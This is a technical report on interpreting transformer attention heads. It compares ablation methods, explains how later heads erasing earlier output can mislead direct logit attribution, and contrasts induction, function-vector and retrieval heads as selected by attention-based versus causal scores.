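An ablation can also miss heads that steer other heads if it prevents later attention patterns from changing. Olsson and colleagues distinguish two ways of zero-ablating a head. In a full ablation, they set its output to zero and let everything later respond. A pattern-preserving ablation takes two runs:

1. Run the model normally and save the attention pattern of every head.
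2. Run it again with the chosen head's output set to zero, and force all heads to use their saved patterns.

In the second run, the ablation can still change the values that later heads read, but changes to their queries or keys have no effect. The method therefore measures a head's influence on the content that later heads move, but not on where they attend.

In an invented example, a later head chooses between "Mary" and "John". It would add 4 to the logit difference if it attended only to "Mary" and subtract 4 if it attended only to "John". Without help, it gives both names the same score and so a weight of 0.5 each, and its contributions cancel. An earlier steering head lowers the score for "John" by 2, which changes the weights to 0.88 and 0.12. The later head then contributes:

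0.88 × 4 − 0.12 × 4 ≈ 3.05

The steering head writes nothing along the direction that separates the names, so its DLA is zero. A full ablation returns both weights to 0.5 and removes the entire logit difference of 3.05. A pattern-preserving ablation leaves the weights at 0.88 and 0.12, and the logit difference doesn't change.

Suppose another early head writes at the position of "Mary" and supplies 1 of the 4 points that the later head can read there, without affecting the later head's attention. Either kind of ablation of this content head removes 0.88 × 1 = 0.88 points.

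| Earlier head | DLA | Loss from full ablation | Loss from pattern-preserving ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering head | 0 | 3.05 | 0 |
| Content head | 0 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

A researcher who used only DLA and the pattern-preserving ablation would conclude that the steering head does nothing. The difference between the two ablations shows how much of a head's effect depends on changes in later attention patterns.

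Olsson and colleagues froze the patterns because, in a model without MLPs, the ablation then subtracts every term that involves the head from the logits, ignoring the final normalisation. This is a principled way to divide up the output, though it works less neatly in models with MLPs.

Whether an ablation preserves the other heads' attention patterns still affects which heads get credit. Olsson and colleagues used pattern-preserving ablations to study in-context learning, which they measured by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. They concluded that almost all in-context learning in small attention-only models comes from induction heads. But an induction head usually relies on a previous-token head to find its target, and with its saved pattern it still finds the target after the previous-token head is ablated. The result supports the claim that induction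 heads supply the useful content, but it doesn't show that the other heads are dispensable.

On IOI, a pattern-preserving ablation should hide most of the effect of the S-Inhibition Heads, because the Name Movers would still attend to "Mary". It should also hide most of the effect of the duplicate-token and induction heads. These act on the S-Inhibition Heads through values, which the ablation lets change, but the S-Inhibition Heads' output affects the answer mainly through the Name Movers' attention, which the ablation holds fixed.

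The two ablations sometimes agree. In *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, Aoyama and Wilcox (2025) ablated heads one at a time to see how this affected the match between a model's predictions and human reading times. They note that full and pattern-preserving ablations gave similar results. One of their five models had a single layer, so the two methods were equivalent because there were no later heads to steer. For the other four, the similarity suggests that the choice of ablation mattered little for this measure, but it could still matter for an individual head on a task like IOI.

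### Attention to a word that holds information about another

Steering can also make an attention pattern hard to interpret from the words alone. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), which describes an Anthropic tool for examining attention heads, gives an example from Anthropic's language model Claude Haiku 3.5. A head in the middle layers attends mostly between places, people and teams, but in one text it attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh".

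They got an idea of what the head was doing from 185 other sentences they wrote, each listing five cities as belonging to one country, although one was foreign. In 98% of these sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of its own. The head's weights fit this behaviour. In the residual stream, a country and its own cities point in somewhat similar directions (average cosine 0.17). After the head turns them into queries and keys, their directions are clearly opposed (−0.47), while those of a country and foreign cities are nearly unrelated (0.01). The head therefore suppresses attention between things that belong together.

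The text with "Ivory Coast" was about a trip to Zambia. Luger and colleagues split the attention score from "Ivory" to "a" into contributions from pairs of features (directions in the model's vectors that stand for particular concepts). The largest contribution came from an Ivory Coast feature at "Ivory" and a Zambian feature at "a". They then searched for an earlier head that could have put the Zambian feature there, and found one that attends from "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit mentioned earlier. This head writes the Zambian features that the later head's keys use. This is K-composition, which also links previous-token heads to induction heads.

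When Luger and colleagues replaced Ivory Coast with Zambia, attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. With Lusaka, Zambia's capital, it was 0.10. One would expect these low values if the head avoids matching Zambia with Zambian information, but most of the fall doesn't depend on Zambia. When they inserted the other 51 African countries, the median attention was 0.27, so something else about "Ivory" must account for much of the original weight. The gap between 0.27 and 0.08 is better evidence for the Zambian feature than the full fall from 0.87.

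Changing the country also tests only the query side. To test the key side, a researcher could ablate the earlier head's output at "a" and see whether attention from "Ivory" falls. Path patching that output into the later head's keys would test the link more precisely. These experiments measure attention, so they don't show how much the later head affects the model's predictions.

Luger and colleagues say they only partly understand this head. Many of its examples on ordinary text don't clearly fit the pattern, and some aren't about places. But the example shows how a head's target can look arbitrary when an earlier head has written information there that isn't apparent from the word itself.

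## A head whose large direct attribution is misleading

DLA ranks the S-Inhibition Heads low although the model depends on them. It can also give a large value to a head that does little to explain the answer. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Janiak, Rager and colleagues, 2024) describes such a head, L0H2 (head 2 in layer 0), in the four-layer language model GELU-4L. On some prompts, its output appears to help the model choose the right next word. But later heads cancel most of that output, and L0H2 writes much the same thing when given unrelated text.

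GELU-4L resembles GPT-2 but has eight heads per layer and a residual stream of 512 dimensions. Elhage and colleagues had pointed out that a transformer's heads and neurons produce far more dimensions of output than the residual stream has, and speculated that some components free up space by deleting what earlier ones wrote. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) summarises the signs of this in the weights. Some MLP neurons write in almost the opposite direction to the one they read, and some heads that attend to the current position have OV matrices with negative eigenvalues, so they reverse part of what they read there.

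Janiak and colleagues define erasure as a sequence of three steps:

1. A component writes its output to the residual stream.
2. Later components read the output and use it.
3. An erasing component reads the output and writes its negative, which removes it.

### Tracing the head's output

To measure how much of a vector b is present in another vector a, Janiak and colleagues use the projection ratio:

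PR(a, b) = (a · b) / ‖b‖²

The ratio is 1 if a is b plus any vector perpendicular to b, 0 if a is perpendicular to b, and −1 if a is −b plus any vector perpendicular to b. Contribution weights have the same form, with one token's term in the head's output as a and the whole output as b.

Here b is the output of L0H2. If a is the residual stream at a later point, the ratio is the share of that output still there. If a is another component's output, the ratio is the share that component adds or removes. The residual stream is a sum, so on any one input the components' ratios add up to the ratio for the residual stream. The table gives medians over 300 random samples of the model's training data.

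| Point in the model | Share of L0H2's output present |
|---|---|
| Before layer 0's attention | About 0 |
| After layer 0's attention | About 1 |
| After layer 1's MLP | About 1 |
| After layer 2's attention | 0.12 |

Six of the eight heads in layer 2 consistently write against L0H2. Together they remove a median of 90.7% of its output, but less than 70% in a quarter of cases and more than 113% in another quarter. When they remove more than 100%, what remains points in the opposite direction.

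These heads might have a low projection ratio because they write in the opposite direction to L0H2 for some reason other than its output. To test whether they respond to L0H2, Janiak and colleagues subtracted its output from what the erasing heads read as values. All other components, and the erasing heads' own queries and keys, still received it. With V-composition blocked, 0.91 of L0H2's output remained after layer 2's attention, compared with 0.12 normally. The median ratio of each erasing head moved close to zero. Janiak and colleagues estimate that around 85% of the erasure in layer 2 depends on V-composition with L0H2.

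These experiments establish the first and third steps of erasure. They don't identify which components use L0H2's output before layer 2 removes it, so temporary storage remains a plausible interpretation of that output.

### What erasure does to DLA

The cancellation contributes to the erasing heads' DLA, so Janiak and colleagues compared that DLA with L0H2's. They took 30 random samples of training data and, at every position, calculated L0H2's DLA for the logit difference between the model's two most likely next tokens.

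The erasing heads also do other things, so their full DLA would mix erasure with unrelated effects. To isolate the erasure, Janiak and colleagues took the erasing heads' normal output and subtracted their output when L0H2's contribution was missing. The DLA of this remainder had a correlation of −0.70 with the DLA of L0H2. The fitted line was roughly:

DLA of the erasure ≈ −0.61 × DLA of L0H2

If L0H2 appears to raise the logit difference by 1, the erasing heads remove 0.61 of that on average, leaving 0.39. The fit is loose, because a correlation of −0.70 accounts for only about half of the variation. An informal early account of the same experiments gives a correlation of only −0.16 when the erasing heads' whole output is used instead of the isolated part, so a researcher who simply compared the heads' DLA values would probably have missed the relationship.

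The 61% is lower than the 90.7% partly because DLA measures cancellation along the direction that separates two tokens, while the projection ratio measures it along L0H2's own output. The part of the erasing heads' output that is perpendicular to L0H2's can still have a component along the token direction. If these heads always wrote exactly −0.907 times L0H2's output, the slope would also be −0.907.

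### Four prompts and unrelated text

Janiak and colleagues then looked for prompts on which L0H2's DLA would mislead a researcher. They picked four tokens whose unembedding vectors point in a similar direction to the head's output, and for each token they wrote a prompt that makes it the model's top prediction.

| Prompt | Top prediction | Second prediction | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the" | "bottom" | "top" | 1.07 |
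| "I went to university at Michigan" | "State" | "University" | 1.89 |
| A Python class with a method that begins with "def" | Two underscores | "get" | 3.02 |
| "The church I go to is the Seventh-day Adventist" | "Church" | "church" | 0.94 |

On the cupboard prompt, DLA suggests that L0H2 helps the model prefer "bottom" to "top". If the head did this by using the sentence's earlier mention of the top, its DLA should fall when it no longer receives that sentence. Janiak and colleagues replaced the head's input with its input from each of 300 unrelated texts of the same length, and recalculated its DLA for "bottom" over "top" each time. The value hardly changed, either on this prompt or on the other three.

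The researchers repeated the test on the four other heads with the highest direct logit attribution (DLA) on these prompts. The DLA of those heads changed sharply, so the test can detect when a head's DLA depends on the prompt.

Janiak and colleagues looked for tokens that L0H2's output happens to favour, so the prompts show that DLA can mislead but not how often it does. The unrelated texts also had the same number of tokens as the prompts, so the head's output could still depend on position. According to the informal account, L0H2 resembles a head that carries positional information.

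### Erasure and insensitivity to the input

Later heads erase L0H2's output, and, separately, that output carries no information about the particular prompt. The projection ratios, the blocked V-composition and the opposing DLA values are evidence of the erasure. Janiak and colleagues also treat the unchanged DLA under replaced inputs as a sign of erasure, but it shows only that L0H2 is insensitive to the prompt. That test measures only what L0H2 itself writes, so it would give the same result in a model with no erasing heads.

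Either property can occur without the other, and each changes what a large DLA means.

| Head's output | If it lasts | If later heads erase it |
|---|---|---|
| Varies with the prompt | DLA measures a contribution to this answer | DLA overstates that contribution |
| Is the same on every prompt | DLA measures a fixed preference between tokens | DLA overstates that preference |

L0H2 belongs in the bottom right cell. Janiak and colleagues conclude that it does not directly contribute to the four predictions, which slightly overstates their evidence. Its fixed preference for "bottom" over "top" still raises the logit difference on the cupboard prompt, and the heads in layer 2 may cancel only part of it. But the preference can't explain why the model predicts "bottom" after this prompt and not after some other sentence.

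DLA includes this preference because it compares the head's output o with no output at all. Comparing o with the head's average output ō over many texts would remove it:

DLA relative to the average = (u(bottom) − u(top)) · (o − ō) / σ

If the averages are taken separately for each position, this should be close to zero for L0H2, but it can still be large for a head that responds to the prompt.

The two properties may be connected. An erasing head writes a weighted average of what it reads at several positions. It can cancel L0H2's output at the current position only if it attends there or L0H2 writes something similar at the positions it does attend to. An output that barely depends on the text is therefore easy to erase. Janiak and colleagues did not test this or measure how the model's predictions change without L0H2. The head may still matter through the components that read its output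 before layer 2.

They recommend testing DLA on varied prompts with different correct answers, because averaging can cancel spurious results. This works when the spurious result comes from a fixed preference. If a head always favours "Mary" over "John" by 0.4, its DLA on IOI is 0.4 when Mary is the right answer and −0.4 when John is, so it averages zero over a balanced set. But averaging doesn't reveal erasure, because a head that always writes towards the correct name keeps its high average even if later heads remove everything it writes. They also recommend combining DLA with activation patching, which does address erasure.

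Gema and colleagues designed their score for retrieval heads to correct for fixed preferences. They take what a head contributes by attending to the relevant passage and subtract what it contributes by attending to the rest of the text, scaled to the same length. This cancels anything the head writes regardless of where it attends. They also found that ablating heads that push towards the right answer mainly from irrelevant text did about as little damage as ablating random heads. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because their ablation replaces only the head's query, so a head that writes the same thing wherever it attends would still write it.

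### Erasure in other models

Janiak and colleagues studied one head in one small model and say that further research is needed to establish how far the result generalises. Later work suggests that erasure is common, though most of that work concerns whole layers or single neurons.

*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) measures the cosine similarity between each layer's output and the residual stream it is added to. A negative cosine means that the layer removes some of what is already there. After the first layer, most layers in the first half of the network tend to do this. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) finds the same pattern across model sizes, and reports that layers abruptly switch to strengthening what is there near the middle of the network. Neither paper's measurements identify which component's output a layer removes, but both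 suggest that later layers are especially likely to remove what early heads write.

The weights of individual neurons show a different pattern. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) reports that most neurons in the later layers have output weights that point partly against their input weights, while neurons that reinforce what they read are plentiful in the early-middle layers. The results need not conflict, because an analysis of weights counts every neuron equally, however rarely it is active, and covers only the directions each neuron reads. Single neurons can also erase in a layer that helps the answer overall, as Rushing and Nanda found in the last MLP of Pythia-160M.

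Patrawala and colleagues, who found that adjacent layers partly oppose each other in five of seven model families, also measured which directions the next layer removes. They approximated the next layer by a linear map and looked for directions that it scales by a factor λ. If the earlier layer adds a vector Δ along such a direction, the next layer adds λΔ, so what remains is:

Δ + λΔ = (1 + λ)Δ

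Where the layers opposed each other, the values of λ for the strongest parts of the earlier layer's output clustered near −1 and 0.5. The next layer therefore removes some of these parts and makes others about one and a half times as large. DLA would overstate the effect of a head that writes in a direction the next layer removes, and understate the effect of one that writes in a direction it amplifies.

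In the larger models, MLPs do most of the removing, and they remove the output of the layer just before them, whereas in GELU-4L, attention heads remove L0H2's output after it has lasted through all of layer 1. GPT-2 is one of the exceptions to the pattern in larger models, although averages over whole layers could miss a single head whose output is erased.

### Early layers and the output vocabulary

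L0H2's alignment with "bottom" and "Church" may be a coincidence. Later components use an early head's output, so the head doesn't have to write in the directions that the unembedding matrix reads. Only the last layers have to match those directions, as *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) explains. The same problem affects the logit lens, which applies the unembedding to the whole residual stream at an intermediate layer. Its readings are unreliable in early layers, and it fails entirely on some models, including BLOOM and OPT.

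The arithmetic of DLA remains valid for an early head, but a large value may be incidental to the head's function.

Two methods try to translate early outputs. The tuned lens trains a linear map with an added constant for each layer, so that the translated residual stream predicts the model's final output. The Jacobian lens estimates how a small change at a given layer changes the final residual stream, averages this over prompts and token positions, and then applies the unembedding, as *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) describes. If A is the matrix for the head's layer in either method, the corrected score is:

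corrected score = u · A o

Here u is the answer's unembedding vector, and the formula leaves out normalisation. Both methods include some of what later layers usually do with the output, so they measure more than the direct effect. Gema and colleagues note that the tuned lens can't detect a head whose output starts to favour the answer only after an MLP has transformed it nonlinearly. An average over prompts can also miss a response specific to one prompt.

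When Gema and colleagues applied the tuned lens to Google's Gemma-3-27B, two more heads, both in layer 11, ranked among the top-scoring ones, but most of those were still in layers 35 to 60. In the smaller Gemma-3-12B, several heads in layer 0 scored highly by direct contribution, but patching heads one at a time did not identify them. Gema and colleagues suggest that later components may cancel what these heads write, as in GELU-4L, or that other heads may compensate when one is altered, but they can't tell which. A fixed preference is a less likely explanation, because their score subtracts it. Tracing the projection ratio of these heads through the later layers would test for cancellation.

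DLA can also favour late components without erasure. In a model examined in *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), DLA attributed about twice as much direct contribution to the later half of the layers as to the earlier half. But removing the top 16 components from the later half changed 32% of predictions, compared with 29% for the earlier half.

Direct attribution can be accurate for late components. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) studied how GPT-2 small completes a pair of years so that the second is later than the first. For neurons in layer 10, the second-to-last layer, projecting outputs onto the vocabulary and path patching their direct effects gave nearly identical patterns that differed only in size. Both methods measure direct effects, so their agreement doesn't show that direct attribution is reliable for early heads or for heads whose output is erased by later layers.

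### How much the final normalisation matters

Even as a measure of direct effect, DLA is exact only if σ stays fixed. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, let σ respond. They subtract the head's output c from the final residual stream r and normalise again:

exact direct effect = logit from r − logit from (r − c)

They compared this with DLA for the attention heads of GPT-2 small, using the logit of the correct next token on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens. The average difference was 49% of the average size of the exact effect, with a 95% confidence interval from 30% to 66%.

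The earlier formula for repair by normalisation shows where such a large error can come from. With σ′ again the factor after the head's removal, and ignoring constant terms, it becomes:

DLA − exact direct effect = (σ/σ′ − 1) × (logit − DLA)

Suppose the logit is 10, a head's DLA is 0.06 and σ/σ′ is 1.002. The error is about 0.02, so the exact effect is about 0.04 and DLA overstates it by half. For a head with a DLA of 1, the same change in σ would cause an error of about 2%. DLA is therefore least reliable for heads with small effects. The error also depends on how much each head changes σ, so DLA can rank heads with similar values in the wrong order.

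The 49% probably overstates the problem for logit differences, because the error is then multiplied by the rest of the logit difference, which is usually smaller than a token's full logit. With a total difference of 3.56, as on IOI, the small head in the example would have an error of 0.007, or 13% of its exact effect.

Baroni and colleagues also removed the cause of the problem by replacing σ with a fixed average. They did this in one normalisation step at a time, fine-tuning the model after each replacement, until none of the original steps were left. Across the four sizes of GPT-2, this raised the loss on filtered text by 0.03 to 0.10 relative to the best comparison model. Because σ was fixed, DLA matched the exact direct effect in GPT-2 small, with an error of 0%. A version with the same amount of fine-tuning but standard normalisation had an error of 58%, so fine-tuning alone did not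 remove the error.

A model without this normalisation is a useful stand-in for GPT-2, but its internals are similar, not identical. Baroni and colleagues found that their modified models were more overconfident and that fewer heads used the first token as an attention sink. A head's role in the modified model therefore needs checking in the original.

An exact direct effect can mislead in the same way as L0H2's DLA. Baroni and colleagues subtract the head's output only at the end of the model, after any erasing heads have read it and written against it. Those heads' contributions remain in r − c, so the subtraction removes the original write but not its cancellation. If GELU-4L had no normalisation, L0H2's direct effect on "bottom" could be exact even though most of it never reached the answer.

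## Heads chosen by attention pattern and heads chosen by causal effect

A large language model has hundreds or thousands of attention heads, too many to study one at a time, so researchers score every head and study the highest-scoring ones. Some scores are based on a head's attention pattern and others on the effect of intervening on the head. Researchers can find different heads for the same behaviour depending on which kind of score they use.

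The best-studied example is in-context learning, in which a model learns a task from its prompt without any change to its weights. After "hot: cold, big: small, fast:", a model can continue with "slow", although the prompt never mentions opposites. Two kinds of head might explain this. Researchers identify induction heads by their attention patterns, and function-vector heads by the effect of patching their outputs into another prompt.

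### The induction score

The induction score is a head's average attention to the token that followed an earlier copy of the current one. Researchers usually calculate it on repeated random tokens, as in the test of GPT-2 small's induction heads. For a sequence of N tokens followed by its copy, *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) defines it as:

induction score = Σ a(i, i − N + 1) / (N − 1), summed over i = N + 1 to 2N − 1

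Here a(i, j) is the attention weight from position i to position j. In the sequence "lamp river nine lamp river nine", a head scores 0.8 if it attends from the second "lamp" to the first "river" with weight 0.9 and from the second "river" to the first "nine" with weight 0.7.

The prompt about opposites ends in a colon, and its two earlier colons are followed by "cold" and "small". At the final colon, a head with a perfect induction pattern attends to those two words. If it copies them, it raises their logits, and both are wrong answers. The model needs more than literal copying to answer "slow".

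Olsson and colleagues argued in 2022 that induction heads play a major role in in-context learning generally, including in large models. They defined induction heads as heads that copy repeated sequences, because weights are harder to analyse in models with MLPs. They then tried to show that the same heads do more than copy. They regarded repeating an arbitrary sequence as a simple form of learning from examples.

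### The function-vector score

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, started from the effect instead. Their procedure for one head and one task has four steps:

1. Run the model on many prompts with correct examples, and average the head's output at the final token.
2. Take a prompt and shuffle the answers among its examples, as in "hot: small, big: cold, fast:".
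3. Run the model on the shuffled prompt, replacing the head's output at the final token with the average from step 1.
4. Record how much the probability of the right answer, "slow", rises.

If the probability rises from 0.05 to 0.12, the head scores 0.07 on this prompt. Its overall score is the average over many prompts and tasks. The inserted output is an average over prompts that ask about different words, so it contains little about "fast", and most of its effect must come from information about the task.

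Todd and colleagues call this score an "average indirect effect", meaning the part of the examples' effect that passes through the head. In this report's terms, it is a total effect, because every later component can respond to the inserted output.

They then added the average outputs of the ten highest-scoring heads in GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, to form a function vector for each task. Adding this vector at layer 9 of 28 raised average accuracy on six tasks from 39.1% to 90.8% with shuffled examples, and from 5.5% to 57.5% with no examples. These figures include only questions that GPT-J answers correctly when given ten correct examples. The test without examples used the summed vector, so it does not show what any single head can do on such a prompt.

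Adding the vector in late layers had much less effect. Todd and colleagues infer that the vector triggers nonlinear computation in later layers instead of acting directly on the output. If so, DLA would underestimate these heads' effect.

### Which heads matter for learning from examples

Both kinds of head had been proposed as explanations for in-context learning, so *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared them in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters: seven Pythia models, four versions of GPT-2, and Llama 2. For each kind, the paper used the 2% of heads with the highest scores.

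Seven of the 12 models had no head in both groups, and in the other five the overlap was between 5% and 15%. The absence of overlap means little in the smallest models. In four models, the top 2% is about one to three heads, so a single shared head would be an overlap of at least a third. If the two scores were unrelated, the expected overlap would be only 2%. But the scores are related, since in most models the function-vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile by induction score, and the induction heads ranked similarly by function-vector score.

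This correlation affects the ablations. Yin and Steinhardt mean-ablated between 1% and 20% of the heads, starting from the top of each ranking, and measured accuracy on 19 tasks with ten examples in each prompt. Removing function-vector heads lowered accuracy the most, but removing induction heads also lowered it more than removing random heads did. The two effects converged as more heads were removed. This would be expected if many function-vector heads rank just below the strongest induction heads, because removing the top 10% by induction score would then remove many of them too.

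They therefore repeated the experiment while sparing the top 2% of the other group. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads now did about as little damage as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads still reduced accuracy substantially, and the gap between the two grew with model size. In the smallest model, both groups mattered about equally.

This is strong evidence that the induction score is a poor guide to which heads a large model needs for these tasks. It is weaker evidence about mechanisms, for two reasons. First, the function-vector score already measures a head's effect on answers to prompts with examples, so it has an advantage in predicting which ablations will reduce accuracy on such prompts. Yin and Steinhardt scored and tested heads on different tasks, which prevents the most direct circularity, but the tasks have the same format.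 Second, ablating a head that scores highly on both measures removes everything the head does, so the result does not show whether the accuracy came from its induction behaviour or from the task information it carries.

### Two measures of in-context learning

Yin and Steinhardt attribute most of the disagreement with earlier work to the choice of metric. Olsson and colleagues used the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens, which Yin and Steinhardt call the token-loss difference, rather than accuracy on tasks. By this measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in the larger GPT-2 and Pythia models and in Llama 2, although the gap between the two groups shrank as model size increased. In the smallest models, neither group mattered much more than random heads.

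The token-loss difference can hide a large drop in performance. In an invented example, removing group A raises the loss equally at both positions, so the difference stays the same, while removing group B raises the loss mainly at the later position.

| Heads removed | Loss at token 50 | Loss at token 500 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.00 | 2.60 | 0.40 |
| Group A | 3.20 | 2.80 | 0.40 |
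| Group B | 3.02 | 2.72 | 0.30 |

By the token-loss difference, only group B matters, even though removing group A makes the predictions worse at both positions.

Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, repeated the ablations on three new models of about three billion parameters and found the same split between the two metrics. They also measured the loss at each position with 9% of heads removed. Beyond the first few tokens, the damage from removing function-vector heads mostly levelled off, while the damage from removing induction heads kept growing. In the standard model, removing function-vector heads still did more damage than removing induction heads late in the text. Later predictions can therefore depend on function-vector heads even when removing them has little effect on the token-loss difference.

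The same metric limits a newer result in favour of induction heads. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) identified the training texts that contribute most to forming induction heads in Pythia models of 14 to 160 million parameters. Many were highly repetitive, such as XML and LaTeX code. The heads formed later when the identified texts were removed from part of the training and earlier when they were repeated, while random texts had no such effect. In-context learning rose and fell with the heads.

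Chen and colleagues consider this causal evidence that induction heads support in-context learning, but they measured in-context learning by the drop in loss from early to late tokens. Their result does not contradict Yin and Steinhardt, who measured accuracy on tasks and found the clearest differences in larger models. The experiment also doesn't rule out that repetitive texts teach a model to use context in ways that don't depend on induction heads.

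### How the heads change during training

In the Pythia models, induction heads appear after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Accuracy on prompts with examples starts to improve when the induction heads appear and continues to rise as function-vector scores increase. Yin and Steinhardt followed individual heads over eight checkpoints and found that many of the heads that became function-vector heads had high induction scores early in training, which later declined. They found no head that changed in the other direction.

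They suggest that induction is a simpler mechanism that helps a model learn the function-vector mechanism, which then replaces it. Alternatively, these heads may keep doing induction alongside something else, and their induction scores fall because their attention becomes more varied. They consider this less likely because removing function-vector heads without high induction scores still hurts performance a lot.

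That argument is weaker than it seems. The ablation spared only the top 2% of induction heads, and a typical function-vector head ranks just below them, so many of the ablated heads may have had some induction behaviour. We can't tell how much from percentiles, because a head can rank in the 90th percentile with a low score if most heads score close to zero.

### Whether the pattern is missing or the score misses it

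Function-vector heads have a strong effect and a clear attention pattern on the prompts where they matter, but a test on random tokens can miss the pattern. Todd and colleagues plotted the attention of their ten GPT-J heads on two tasks and found that, at the final token, the heads attended mainly to the examples' answers. An induction head would attend to the same positions, since each answer follows an earlier copy of the final separator. On other text with repeated tokens, however, not all ten heads showed the induction pattern.

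One reason a head can fail the test is that it matches something other than identical tokens. Using HeadVis, Luger and colleagues found such "fuzzy" induction heads in Claude Haiku 3.5. In one poem, a head attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream", although "gleam" has not occurred before. The pair of features contributing most to this attention was an "ea" sound at the end of a line and a line break after an "ee" sound. The OV circuit then works as in an ordinary induction head, reading a line break and raising the logit of a line break.

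Other heads matched words across languages, opposites, the first items of two lists, or family terms such as "aunt" and "uncle". Luger and colleagues calculated the induction score on ordinary text instead of random tokens, but it still counted only exact matches. The score worked well for heads in early layers, which often copy literally, but did not track heads in later layers, which match more loosely.

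A head's induction score could therefore fall during training because the head has switched from exact to fuzzy matching, even though it still performs induction. Nobody has shown this for the Pythia heads. A researcher could test it by scoring the same checkpoints on sequences that repeat earlier words as translations or synonyms.

Fuzzy matching also cannot fully explain function-vector heads, because a head that finds "cold" by a fuzzy match and copies it still gives the wrong answer to "fast:". A function-vector head has to differ in both where it attends and what it writes. Luger and colleagues did not calculate function-vector scores or report how much removing the fuzzy heads changes the model's predictions, so how the two kinds of head are related remains open.

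*Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) describes heads that seem to combine both ideas. It used path patching to study how a model continues a series of additions whose answers are all one too high. After 16 examples, the model followed the pattern and gave answers that were one too high 86% of the time. Six heads appeared necessary. They form a structure like that of induction heads, but at the equals sign they write the instruction to add one instead of a copied token. Each head contributes a different part of that instruction.

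Induction heads can also depend on heads that neither score selects. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) selected heads whose outputs revealed which context a sequence belonged to. Zero-ablating these heads reduced the model's accuracy much more than ablating random heads did, and made the induction heads worse at learning where to attend.

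### Heads that work against the examples

The function-vector score ranks heads by how much they raise the probability of the right answer, so heads that use the examples but lower that probability usually come at the bottom. To find both kinds, Wang (2026, *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*) selected heads in three Pythia models mainly by DLA, including whether it changed when the examples' labels were shuffled. Each prompt gave four pairs of numbers, each labelled A or B by a hidden rule, such as whether the pair's sum was above 7, and the model had to label a fifth pair.

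Path patching then divided the heads across the six combinations of model and task into 54 "writers", which support the correct label, and 27 "cancellers", which oppose it. In one combination, removing the writers lowered the correct label's log-probability advantage by 0.25, and removing the cancellers raised it by 0.29. Removing both groups left it almost unchanged, so a researcher who removed all the selected heads at once might conclude that none of them mattered.

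The attention patterns of writers and cancellers differ only in degree. Writers gave 34% to 52% of their attention to the example labels, and cancellers gave 9 to 17 percentage points less. Attention to the labels isn't enough to identify a writer, since one of the strongest cancellers in Pythia-410M, head 11.4, gets almost all of its negative DLA from those positions.

Removing the cancellers raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. However, these models do poorly on the tasks. On one, Pythia-410M answered 54.6% of questions correctly, and guessing would give 50%. The cancellers' role also changes between tasks. One group that opposed the right label here supported the right answer when the task was to give opposites. It is therefore unclear how far the division applies to heads chosen by the original function-vector score, or to tasks that a model does well.

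### Retrieval heads

The choice of score matters just as much for retrieval heads, which fetch information from a long text. The usual test hides a short passage, the "needle", in a long irrelevant text and asks a question that the passage answers. Wu and colleagues, who introduced the term, count a head as copying an answer token if, while the model generates that token, the head's largest attention weight is on the same token in the needle. The score is:

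retrieval score = answer tokens that the head copies / all answer tokens

If the answer is "a red kite" and the head puts its largest weight on the right word for "red" and "kite" but not for "a", it scores 2/3. *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) counts any head that scores above 0.1 as a retrieval head. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) uses the same kind of score with an adjustable threshold.

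Although this score refers to copying, it measures only whether the head attends to a token that the model then outputs, not what the head writes. It also counts only the largest attention weight. A head that gives 0.6 to an attention sink and 0.3 to "kite" gets no credit for "kite", even if the sink's value vector is so short that "kite" supplies most of the head's output.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, object that the score misses heads that find relevant text without copying it word for word. They instead add up the attention from the question to the passages that contain the answer and divide by the number of question tokens. They also replace the artificial needle test with more realistic questions about long texts.

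In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads, eight heads were in the top 32 of both rankings, compared with about one expected by chance. Zhang and colleagues emphasise how different the two sets are. As with induction and function-vector heads, the scores are related but select mostly different heads.

They then masked each set of 32 heads and ran the needle test. Masking the heads chosen by the new score made the model fail almost completely. Masking the original retrieval heads did much less damage, even though those heads were chosen on the needle test itself and the new ones on 70 examples of a different task. The result shows that one attention score can predict the effect of removing heads much better than another. It doesn't favour causal scores over attention scores, because both scores rely on attention.

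Zhang and colleagues also used the selected heads' attention to rank passages from long conversations. The top five contained 85.6% of the relevant passages, compared with 78.2% for a similar method that uses all heads. This shows that the selected heads attend to the right passages, but the evidence that the model's own answer depends on those heads comes from the masking experiment.

*DySCO* (2026) adopts the new score and describes the usual practice as taking the top 1% to 2% of heads. The logit-contribution score of Gema and colleagues also accounts for what a head writes but, like DLA, misses heads that matter mainly through later components.

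### How well attention scores predict the effect of ablation

Attention scores and ablations agree most when the task closely resembles the test used to compute the score. According to *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025), removing more than three of the heads with the highest induction scores effectively disabled Llama-3.1-8B's ability to detect certain patterns in sequences. An induction score measures attention to repeated patterns, so agreement on this task is less surprising than it would be on a task like finding opposites.

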